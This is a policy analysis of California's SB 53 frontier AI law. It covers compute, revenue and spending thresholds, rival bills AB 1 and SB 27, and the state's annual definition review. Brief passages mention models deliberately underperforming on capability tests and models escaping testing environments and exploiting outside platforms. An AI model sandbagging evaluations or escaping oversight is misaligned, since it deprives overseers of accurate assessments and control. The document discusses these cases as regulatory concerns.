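A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and in later modifications. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." at least the specified amount of compute. The first definition counts all the compute that went into the model, regardless of who used it, while the second seems to count only what the person in question used or intends to use.

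If a retailer takes a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it for customer service with another 10^24, the total is 1.21 × 10^26, so the resulting model is a frontier model. But the retailer itself used only a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

Curl, by contrast, argues that the statute seems to count the base model's compute. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might then technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. One could support this reading by noting that the developer definition refers back to the "technical specifications" in the model definition, which include the original training run. But this reading makes the phrase about what "the person has used" nearly redundant, because anyone who trained a frontier model would satisfy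 it automatically, and courts generally try to give every phrase some effect. The narrower reading therefore seems better, though no court has settled the question.

The narrower reading also has a drawback, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or sharpen a dangerous skill. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Curl worries that application developers such as Cursor (coding tools) and Harvey (legal tools) could offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight by building on open-weight models. The original developer, if the law covers it, must still consider foreseeable misuse of the models it releases, but it cannot assess every modification that others will make.

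A frontier model can even exist without a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues the training with another 6 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough to qualify as a frontier developer. A court might treat them as a single developer if they had planned this together, but would have more difficulty doing so if the second company had only downloaded the first one's weights.

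Curl proposes counting all the compute that went into a model but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The Department of Technology could recommend such a change. It would lead to new disputes over what counts as "substantial", especially for companies like Cursor, which sells an AI product but may build its models on another developer's.

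The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a numerical threshold instead. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the retailer's base model, that would be 4 × 10^25 operations, 40 times what the retailer used. This threshold is clearer than Curl's test, but it generally exempts modifications that use little compute, even those made solely to remove safeguards.

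Both approaches also require knowing how much compute was used to train the base model, which Alibaba, for example, did not disclose for Qwen. The formula can sometimes give a good enough estimate anyway. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer plausibly used between 20 trillion and 60 trillion tokens, the original run took between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This range is too wide for a precise count, but all of it is below 10^26.

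### Revenue

California already combines compute with revenue by classing a frontier developer as "large" only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first proposed a revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Revenue is also a practical measure because companies record it anyway and it doesn't change when someone invents a better training method.

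However, revenue measures a company's past sales, not what it is building. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no product could train one of the most capable models in the world and still not count as large, so it would avoid the heavier duties and the fines. The insurance company with the mediocre model would count as large because of its insurance revenue. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that grew very quickly in 2026 might not count as large until 2027.

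### Research spending and SB 27

Two California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 would use research spending instead. One of them, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would amend SB 53 to reserve the strongest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would also lower the threshold for frontier models to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

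Senator Josh Becker unveiled SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta the same day (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes the event). It is a much more ambitious bill. It would cap the share of computing power that covered companies may use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to develop the next one. These limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which has to meet two conditions:

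- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the last 12 months, counting compute and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company is trying to build. A spending threshold would cover a well-funded startup with little revenue, but not an insurer with high revenue that spends little on AI. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending and has no compute threshold. The Reason Foundation describes it as covering any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

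Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, give the most detailed criticism of its definition in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They note that the $1 billion threshold counts only spending on research on models above 10^25 operations. A company that spent $900 million on such models and $500 million on smaller ones would not be covered, despite spending $1.4 billion in total. The bill's limits also apply only to models above 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that line could probably already outperform the older, larger models that would remain available for research under a delay of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

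Outsourcing is another concern. A startup outside the definition could use a very large developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and the results might get back to that developer. Counting spending across affiliates would not help if the two companies were independent. Companies also have some freedom in how they account for research, for example in how they divide the cost of chips that both train models and serve customers.

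Lowering the model threshold to 10^25 operations has met opposition too. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figure, and in October the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point if the model threshold is the only test, because on the same assumptions as before, 10^25 operations cost under $6 million in chip rental, which many startups can afford. But few startups spend $100 million a year on frontier research, so a low model threshold does much less harm when a law also sets a high threshold for companies, as AB 1 does for its strongest duties.

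### Measured capability

Since the laws are concerned with what models can do, the most direct approach would be to test the models. A legislature could cover any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or can break into a well-defended network by itself. The definition would then apply equally to giant models and to efficient, distilled or fine-tuned ones. Arnold and Bernardo consider such evaluations a better proxy for risk than compute, and more likely to stay accurate.

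The main drawback is that a developer can't test a model until it exists, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts. Some important duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, should begin before the final tests. A law could partly solve this by requiring tests during training, though that would mean more work for developers.

Testing is also less objective than counting operations, because results depend on how hard the testers try and how much inference they allow. A model that fails in one attempt may succeed in 50, so a capability-based definition would have to specify the test conditions. Developers could train models to do badly on the legal test while remaining capable elsewhere, and a model might also underperform deliberately. If capability were the only criterion, every small developer would have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

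A law could also set its threshold by a model's number of users, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives as an example of a threshold based on downstream impact. This suits harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as bad medical advice. It is a poor fit for catastrophic risk, because one malicious user can be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a model has no public users while its developer is testing it internally.

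### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a broader change, in which laws would mainly regulate companies rather than individual models. A company's legal duties could then cover all its relevant activities, including its security, its internal use of AI and its smaller models. Nobody would need to decide whether a distilled model counted as a new one. This would have been useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the danger came from how a company was running its agents as well as how it had trained them.

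In April 2025 comments on California's draft policy report, Arnold and Bernardo favored compute thresholds, combined with other measures, over thresholds for developers. They argued that the distinctive features of foundation models come from the models themselves, not from the companies that make them, which vary a great deal. A threshold based on company size could miss a dangerous model from a small company and cover many harmless ones from a large company. Legislators would also still need a way to decide which companies to cover, probably revenue or spending, and any measure they chose would have its own faults.

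The two approaches are more compatible than this debate suggests, because a law can use models to decide which companies it covers and then impose duties on each company as a whole. SB 53 does this to a limited extent. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single frontier model, but most of the resulting duties concern its frontier models rather than its other models.

### Compute as a first filter

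The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it is an easy first filter to apply. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, and outsiders can often make a fair estimate. Models ten times above or below the threshold are clear cases, so difficult ones are fairly rare. Compute is also hard to fake on a large scale, and it still correlates with ability. Arnold and Bernardo compare the unavoidable arbitrariness of any threshold to that of a 65 mph speed limit, which is useful even though driving at 66 is hardly more dangerous.

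Critics are right that this doesn't make compute a good measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's warning that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which led her to call hard-coded thresholds shortsighted. Her objection is strong against a law that assigns serious duties by compute alone, but weaker against one that uses compute only to decide who must look more closely. *Beyond Training* similarly calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that is necessary but not sufficient.

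A law might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to run a standard set of capability tests, and impose further duties only on those whose models do well. A developer covered by mistake would then only have to complete one round of testing. Legislators could also let developers apply to have a model removed from coverage. Arnold and Bernardo suggest this for models that have contributed to no specific risk after months of use, or that people have stopped using.

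The table compares how SB 53 and the two new bills would treat five imaginary developers, assuming the bills keep SB 53's approach to fine-tuning and distillation.

| Developer | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced | SB 27's limits as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue, $2 billion of frontier research and a 3 × 10^26 model | Covered, but not large | Large | Covered |
| Insurer with $10 billion in revenue, $60 million of frontier research and a 1.5 × 10^26 model | Large | Covered, but not large | Not covered |
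| Open-weight laboratory with $300 million of frontier research and a 1.8 × 10^25 model | Not covered | Large | Not covered |
| Retailer that uses 10^24 operations to adapt another company's 1.2 × 10^26 model | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Small company that distils a capable model with 6 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

AB 1 does better than SB 53 in the first three rows. It gives the startup and the open-weight laboratory the strongest duties, and the insurer lighter ones. None of the three reaches the small company in the last row, and lowering the compute threshold enough to include it would also cover many harmless models. The filter needs an exception for these cases, such as a power to cover a particular model when tests show it is dangerous. The EU has one, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic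 risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

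## California's annual review of its definitions

California relies on a yearly review of its definitions. Its officials cannot bring an individual dangerous model under the law, as the European Commission can. SB 53 added section 22757.14 to the Business and Professions Code, which requires the Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's first report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027, with another due every year after that. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no end date for the requirement and includes deadlines as far ahead as 2039.

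"Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" are not on the list. The department can only recommend changes to definitions, and those changes take effect if the Legislature enacts them.

### What the department must do each year

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the section, which gives the department four tasks:

1. Assess recent evidence and developments relevant to SB 53's purposes.
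2. Decide whether and how to update the three definitions to keep them in line with the technology, published research, and any national or international standards that have won wide acceptance.
3. Take five matters into account, such as thresholds in other laws and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it.
4. Send the Legislature a report with its recommendations.

The department decides whether the definitions should change as well as how, so it could recommend no change. It does not have to publish a draft or explain how it weighed the five matters. Legislators do not have to vote on the recommendations or reply to them.

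The same section requires the Attorney General to send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, starting on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of incidents is due the same day. The department will finish its first review without seeing either summary unless the agencies share information earlier.

### The aim of each definition

The section gives the department an aim for each definition.

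| Definition | Current test | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, using or intending to use that much compute | Developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates | "Well-resourced frontier developers" |

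It is unsettled whether "frontier developer" covers companies that adapt someone else's model. The aim for that definition supports excluding a retailer that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model for customer service, because the retailer is not itself at the frontier of AI development. The department could recommend wording that makes this exclusion explicit.

The revenue test only partly achieves its aim, because a well-funded startup with no sales does not count as large. The department could therefore recommend a test based on research spending, as AB 1 now proposes, without exceeding its instructions.

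The aim for "frontier model" is harder to apply because people disagree about what the review is supposed to prevent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the review partly on the ground that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, instead treats the review mainly as a guard against "scope creep", where the threshold needs to rise because growing budgets push more developers over it.

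The wording of the aim fits Orrick's reading better because it refers only to the frontier. The Legislature's findings, which AGORA prints with the statute, also suggest that legislators expected to address dangerous models behind the frontier through "additional legislation". The department could clearly recommend a lower threshold if the most advanced models began to need fewer than 10^26 operations. It would stretch its instructions by recommending that the law cover older or smaller models just because they were dangerous, though it could still warn legislators about them.

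### The five matters

The department must first consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department must align with it as far as it is consistent with SB 53's purposes. For example, if Congress set a threshold of 10^25 operations in a law on catastrophic risk, the department would ordinarily have to recommend the same figure.

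Congress has not yet enacted such a definition. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced. The FRONTIER Act reached the House, but it will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January unless it passes first. Both proposals would also override much of California's law, so enacting a federal definition might make SB 53 irrelevant.

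The department must consider the EU's threshold of 10^25 but need not adopt it. Following the EU could also mean using several criteria, because Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lets regulators consider a model's parameters, training data, cost, energy use and benchmark results, as well as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. CSIS lists the size of covered models as one of four ways frontier AI rules differ in scope, so there is no settled international practice to copy.

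The section does not mention the laws of other states. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a company whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier developer there but not in New York or Illinois. The department may consider such differences between states, and probably should, but none of the five matters specifically requires it to.

The second matter is input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The remaining three concern how easy a definition is to use:

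- **Early determination.** How far can a person tell, "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, whether they will count as a frontier developer or a large one? Earlier is better.
- **Simplicity.** How complicated is it to work out whether the law covers a person or model?
- **Outside verifiability.** Can anyone other than the developer check the answer?

These three resemble the properties that California's Working Group used to compare thresholds, which were determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

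The five matters do not include how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The department considers danger only indirectly, through SB 53's purposes and the instruction to reflect the scientific literature. If it scored its options on the five matters alone, it would tend to favour a convenient rule over one that tracks risk.

### Applying the criteria to compute and capability

The Assembly committee's analysis expressly allows the department to recommend criteria based on what models can do. One such test might cover any model that, under standard conditions, enables people with no laboratory training to complete most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. This test would track danger much more closely than the 10^26 rule, at least for biological weapons. But it does worse on some of the five matters.

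Developers can usually tell early whether the compute rule will cover them. A developer that plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations knows before renting any chips that the law will apply. Coverage is harder to predict near the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, finds the results disappointing, and decides to add 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, so the company becomes a frontier developer partway through the project.

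A developer cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The words "train or deploy" suggest that a result obtained after training but before release still has some value. However, it would come too late for the duties that SB 53 imposes during training, such as incident reporting.

A capability test can be easier for outsiders to check than a compute threshold. Suppose an outsider learns that a company trained a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure is between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26, and the outsider cannot tell whether the law covers the model. But an independent laboratory could test a released model without seeing any of the company's records.

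This advantage is limited because safeguards on the public version may hide what the underlying model can do, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the company's help. California is trying to build the necessary expertise. The Governor of California's November announcement describes a new law, SB 813, under which independent verification organisations can assess models for safety. But the scheme is voluntary, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for choosing these organisations, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The organisations will not be available in time to support the first review.

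Verification is a problem for the existing law too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The same problem affects decisions about which models the act covers. If a company's internal records put a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, no official routinely checks that figure.

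The compute rule is much simpler than a capability test, which has to specify who takes part, what tools they have, how long they get and what counts as success. But Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that critics worry clear thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer planning to use 1.01 × 10^26 operations could cut its training by 1% and avoid every duty in the act, while its model would be almost as capable. Knowing early that the act would apply makes this easier, because the developer can still change its plans. A capability test also creates a cliff, but to avoid the duties a developer has to make its model less dangerous, or at least make it look less dangerous.

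Under the criteria, compute is therefore better for determining early and simply whether a model is covered, while capability better fits SB 53's purposes. Either could be easier to verify. The department could recommend using both, by covering every model above 10^26 operations and any model between 10^25 and 10^26 that passes a capability test. Most developers would still know early whether their models were covered, and only those with models in the middle range would have to wait for test results.

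The department reviews the law's definitions, not developers' duties. It could recommend a definition that depends on a test, but its task under the section does not include recommending that anyone be required to run the test. A developer in the middle range might then prefer not to run it. The Legislature would have to add a testing requirement for the definition to work properly.

Measuring whether a company is well-resourced involves a similar trade-off. Spending on frontier research is closer to the aim than revenue is, but outsiders can rarely check it, whereas they can look up the revenue of any publicly listed company.

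### Whether to add the harm definition

The review probably omits "catastrophic risk" because its scope came from earlier proposals. SB 1047's proposed board and the Attorney General's rulemaking power in an earlier draft of SB 53 both concerned which models or developers the law covered. When legislators replaced the Attorney General's power with the department's review, they kept that focus.

But it is hard to choose a compute threshold without knowing which harms it should guard against. Suppose tests showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help human hackers shut down a hospital network, but only models above 10^26 could give expert help with pathogens. If helping human hackers counted as a catastrophic risk, the department would have good reason to recommend a threshold below 3 × 10^25. It does not count under the current definition, so the department might reasonably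 leave the threshold alone. Its recommendation would therefore depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which it has no duty to examine.

The evidence behind the harm definition's list of conduct also changes. In 2025 the Assembly committee knew of models evading human control only in research settings. By November 2026, the governor's office had cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Legislators are also now considering AB 1, which, according to Mowshowitz, would add a new kind of catastrophic risk called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. A yearly review would be a natural place to consider such changes before they became urgent.

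One objection is that deciding what counts as a catastrophe is a value judgement, which elected legislators should make. The Department of Technology's usual work, which includes approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects, gives it no special insight into whether the casualty threshold should be 50 or 500. Setting compute thresholds is also not part of its usual work, but outside experts can help answer the technical questions involved.

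Companies also need some stability, because they write their frameworks around the harm definition and large developers can be fined for breaking the promises in those frameworks. Reopening the definition every year would give lobbyists a regular chance to narrow it, as legislators mostly did during 2025, though this worry seems somewhat overstated because a recommendation doesn't change the definition by itself and companies can lobby the Legislature in any year.

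The five matters would be poor criteria for reviewing the harm definition. For example, whether a developer can learn early if the law covers it has no bearing on whether election manipulation is a catastrophe. Legislators would need to write other criteria, such as how severe a harm could be, how strong the evidence for it is, and how much AI adds to the danger.

The Legislature can change the harm definition without waiting for a review, as AB 1 shows. But that bill followed a summer of widely reported incidents and an executive order. A regular review would be most useful for problems that have not yet caused a scandal.

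These objections are fairly persuasive about the casualty and damage figures, but less so about the list of conduct or the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators could set the figures themselves and ask the department to report on which dangerous kinds of conduct AI now makes possible. The department could also volunteer this information, since nothing in the section prevents it from commenting on other definitions.

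### Progress of the first review

The California Department of Technology collected input through an online form open to individuals and organisations. The form had a field for each of the three definitions and one for optional input, where respondents could presumably have raised the harm definition. The department also planned information sessions on how to take part. It committed to reviewing only input that arrived before 1 June 2026.

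The department told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information, and it may publish all the responses with the respondents' names. This makes the process more open, but it also prevents developers from using the form to disclose figures such as the exact compute used to develop an unreleased model. Such figures would probably be the most useful evidence for setting a threshold.

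As of 9 December 2026, the department does not appear to have published any stakeholder submissions, a draft or a final report. The report is due by 1 January 2027.

The form closed before the Hugging Face attack became public and before Illinois enacted its law, so respondents could not use it to explain what those events meant for the definitions. The department can still consider both, because its duty to assess recent evidence is not limited to what people submitted.

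The most prominent outside advice came on 10 November in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others. The paper describes which companies the law should cover as one of the early design choices that will "ground how California manages risks for years to come", but its summary does not propose a particular threshold. If those choices do last that long, the first review matters more than later ones, and recommending no changes would itself be an important decision.

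Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the Working Group behind SB 53, and Michael Chen, who now works at the Office of Emergency Services, helped write the report. Their closeness to the law makes their advice more informed, though not entirely disinterested. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. The report also urges California to get enough information about serious incidents and to respond to recursive self-improvement. Both recommendations would probably involve definitions the annual review does not cover.

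In a November report on AI safety, separate from the annual review, the department's parent body, the Government Operations Agency, proposes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this means the new standards would apply regardless of the three scope definitions. The sponsors of AB 1 seem to have read it more narrowly. Mowshowitz describes their bill as implementing the agency's recommendations, but it keeps a compute threshold and lowers it to 10^25.

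The new legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White, three days after the department's report is due. By then, legislators will have two rival sets of scope definitions to consider, in AB 1 and SB 27. The department could still help them by assessing whether 10^25 is a better threshold than 10^26, and whether research spending is a better measure than revenue. If it recommends keeping the current figures, opponents of both bills will probably quote it.

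## Who should have the power to change the definitions

California's Department of Technology can recommend new scope definitions, but they change only if legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it. Two earlier California proposals would have let officials change some definitions by regulation, and the European Commission already has a power of this kind. The case for giving such a power to a technical agency rests on five premises:

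1. Definitions that depend on technology go out of date.
2. Out-of-date definitions do harm.
3. Legislatures are too slow to fix them.
4. An agency has the expertise to do better, or can acquire it.
5. Legislators, courts and the public can hold the agency to account for its changes.

The argument depends on all five premises, which are more convincing for some definitions than for others. So legislators could reasonably let an agency change one term but keep the power to change another.

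### Terms that go out of date

Computer export controls provide a good precedent. In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring American companies to notify the government before selling certain countries a computer that could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second. Ordinary business computers soon passed that limit. Congress had let the president raise it after a waiting period, and by early 2002 it was 190 billion.

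The premise applies mainly to the scope definitions and the list of dangerous conduct, because both depend on claims about what AI models can do. The casualty threshold for catastrophic risk reflects a judgement about how much harm is serious enough to matter, and better chips don't change that judgement. Inflation does erode the $1 billion damage threshold, but a formula could correct for it without giving anyone discretion.

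In its final report, California's Working Group advised policymakers to provide ways to update threshold values and "to change the metrics altogether" (Bommasani et al.). If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient, an agency can lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 4 × 10^25. But if developers start getting most of their gains from inference, training compute may indicate little about a model's abilities at any threshold, and the agency would need a different metric.

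This advice makes delegation more useful but also harder to justify. Lowering a compute threshold to offset more efficient training keeps the law's coverage roughly where legislators set it. Replacing compute with research spending is closer to writing a new law, because it changes which kinds of companies have duties. An agency could reasonably be allowed to change the threshold on its own but need legislators' approval to replace the metric.

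### The harm from an outdated definition

An outdated threshold can miss a dangerous model, as in the earlier example of the specialist laboratory, though this matters less while the law mostly requires documents. Changing a definition too early can also do harm. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed.

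The dilemma gives some support to delegation, because an early mistake is less likely to become entrenched if an agency can correct it the following year. Mistakes about which companies the law covers will also do more harm if legislators add heavier duties. At present, a company covered by mistake has to publish a report, but under some current proposals it might have to admit state-appointed evaluators.

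### Whether legislatures are too slow

Most new California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless two-thirds of each house votes for an urgency measure. If the department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass it that September, the change would normally apply from 1 January 2028. By Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency gains, an ability that required 10^26 operations when the department made its recommendation would by then require about 4 × 10^25. The governor could also veto the bill.

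The Legislature can move much faster than this suggests. Wiener added the duties on AI developers to SB 53 on 8 July 2025, and Newsom signed the bill 83 days later. Agencies can be very slow. The California Privacy Protection Agency asked for early comments on rules for automated decision-making in February 2023, and the state's Office of Administrative Law did not approve the final rules until September 2025.

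However, those privacy rules created new duties, while changing one number in an existing regulation should take much less work. SB 53 also passed quickly partly because of the attention AI was getting. In a year when AI gets little attention, few legislators will work to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25, and that is when an agency would be most useful.

An agency that can act quickly may still not act. The US Treasury could have changed the size of cash transaction that banks must report, but it left the figure at $10,000 for more than fifty years. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised this problem in July 2025, when a draft of SB 53 said that the Attorney General "may" update a definition each year. They pointed out that the Attorney General could just as easily update it every five years. Agencies' speed is therefore a reason to give them this power only if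 they also have a duty to decide whether to make an update.

### Whether the Department of Technology has the expertise

The department usually oversees state information technology projects, which is poor preparation for estimating how quickly training is becoming more efficient or judging whether a test of a model's biological knowledge is any good. Ziosi and coauthors acknowledge in their Carnegie paper that much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and a state department will struggle to match those companies' salaries.

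Wiener seems to have had similar doubts about the department in 2024. A version of SB 1047 recorded by LegiPlex, a legislative database, would have made the new Board of Frontier Models "independent of the Department of Technology". An earlier version would have charged developers fees to pay for specialist staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). SB 53 gave the review to an existing department with other priorities.

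An official who is not an expert can make the decision if experts settle the scientific questions. Under the federal Controlled Substances Act, the US Attorney General decides whether to control a new drug, but must accept the health department's findings on scientific and medical questions. California could similarly require the Department of Technology to accept an independent panel's findings on what models can do, while leaving it to decide where to put the threshold. The state has already recruited outside advisers for the November report on AI safety, and it is building a pool of people to consult. According to the Governor of California, a recent law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

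A lack of expertise is also a problem for the current advisory system. Legislators may not recognise a weak technical recommendation, and may trust it more because it comes from a technical department. They can at least reject it, so the damage is probably smaller than if the same department made binding rules. An agency with a specialist panel and its own budget could plausibly have the necessary expertise, but the department California chose has yet to show that it does.

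### Accountability for an agency's changes

Voters can remove a legislator, unlike a civil servant, for supporting a bad definition. In the letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned against letting bodies outside the Legislature redefine the law's scope "without adequate public input or legislative oversight". They suggested that a legislative committee might review the definitions each year instead, but did not insist on this.

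California's ordinary rulemaking procedure addresses part of this objection. An agency must publish its proposed text, allow at least 45 days for comments and respond to the objections it receives. The Office of Administrative Law then checks whether the agency has the authority to make the rule and has followed the procedure, and anyone affected can challenge the result in court. In one respect, this gives the public more say than SB 53's review, which doesn't require a published draft.

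These checks mostly concern procedure. Courts will rarely overturn a threshold just because another number would have been better, and they usually shouldn't. Legislators can repeal a bad regulation by passing a law, but that takes as long as changing the definition themselves would. The premise about accountability is therefore easiest to defend when legislators have set a clear aim and narrow limits in advance.

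### How California dropped its rulemaking power

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the state's elected Attorney General revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation each year from 2027, taking into account the same five matters that the Department of Technology must now consider. If the Attorney General adopted no regulation, the definition in the statute would have stayed in force. The committee's analysis confirmed that the new definition could use capabilities or money instead of compute, so the draft followed the Working Group's advice about metrics.

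The power extended only to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required the Attorney General to report this promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage the risk. The Legislature would then have had to pass a new law to bring those developers under the act.

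Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the power by saying that it followed the Working Group's advice on adapting thresholds. The California Chamber of Commerce coalition accepted that the law had to adapt but argued that the power depended on a developer's size instead of a model's risk. It also opposed giving "unfettered or unchecked authority" to an office that it suggested lacked the relevant expertise.

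"Unfettered" was an exaggeration, since there was a limit on which developers the Attorney General could cover. The complaint about expertise was fairer. The coalition might also have pointed out a conflict of interest, because the Attorney General would have both decided which companies the act covered and sued them for breaking it.

By September, the bill no longer included this power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not specify whose concerns. The Chamber's letter had raised the matter directly two months earlier, so it probably contributed, though this is an inference. San Francisco Public Press reported more generally that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

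Legislators removed the Attorney General's optional power to make binding changes to the definitions. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but its reviews bind nobody. This makes regular review more likely, though any action afterwards is less likely than before. Legislators also dropped the duty to report on dangerous smaller developers, and none of the department's four tasks replaces it. Dropping this duty was probably a mistake, because it gave the Attorney General no extra power over anyone and addressed the gap that had troubled Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

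### Other designs

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a Frontier Model Division to update the compute thresholds for original training and fine-tuning by regulation, first by 2027 and then every year. The division would have answered to a five-member board. The governor would have appointed one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other two. The regulations would have had to cover the models posing "the greatest risk of enabling critical harms", which is closer to the law's purpose than SB 53's aim of following the frontier.

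However, only the Legislature could have changed the bill's other threshold, which limited it to models costing over $100 million to train. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, $100 million pays for about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. On those assumptions, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not have brought any more models under the law. The division could have narrowed the law's coverage by raising the compute threshold, but could hardly have widened it.

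The New York and Illinois legislatures wrote California's compute and revenue figures into their own statutes. An agency cannot replace an enacted number unless the statute gives it that power, and neither statute appears to. An agency that can make rules to implement a statute may still affect which models and developers it covers by explaining how to count compute or revenue. In the earlier example of a model trained with reinforcement learning, the total passed 10^26 operations only if it included the operations used to generate the model's practice attempts. Without changing the threshold, a rule on whether to include those operations would decide whether the law covered the model.

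The European Union's system is the most developed. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through "delegated acts", rules the Commission makes under a power that legislators have given it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Either can also take back the power.

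The Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. For example, the small company in the earlier comparison distils a capable model using only 6 × 10^24 operations. If the panel found that this model met the act's criteria, the Commission could designate it without also designating harmless models of the same size. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months. A company whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

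The EU lets the Commission use delegated powers to change the threshold and the criteria for designating models, but only legislators can change the definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3. California similarly left "catastrophic risk" out of its annual review, though the EU gave its executive far more power over everything except the harm definition.

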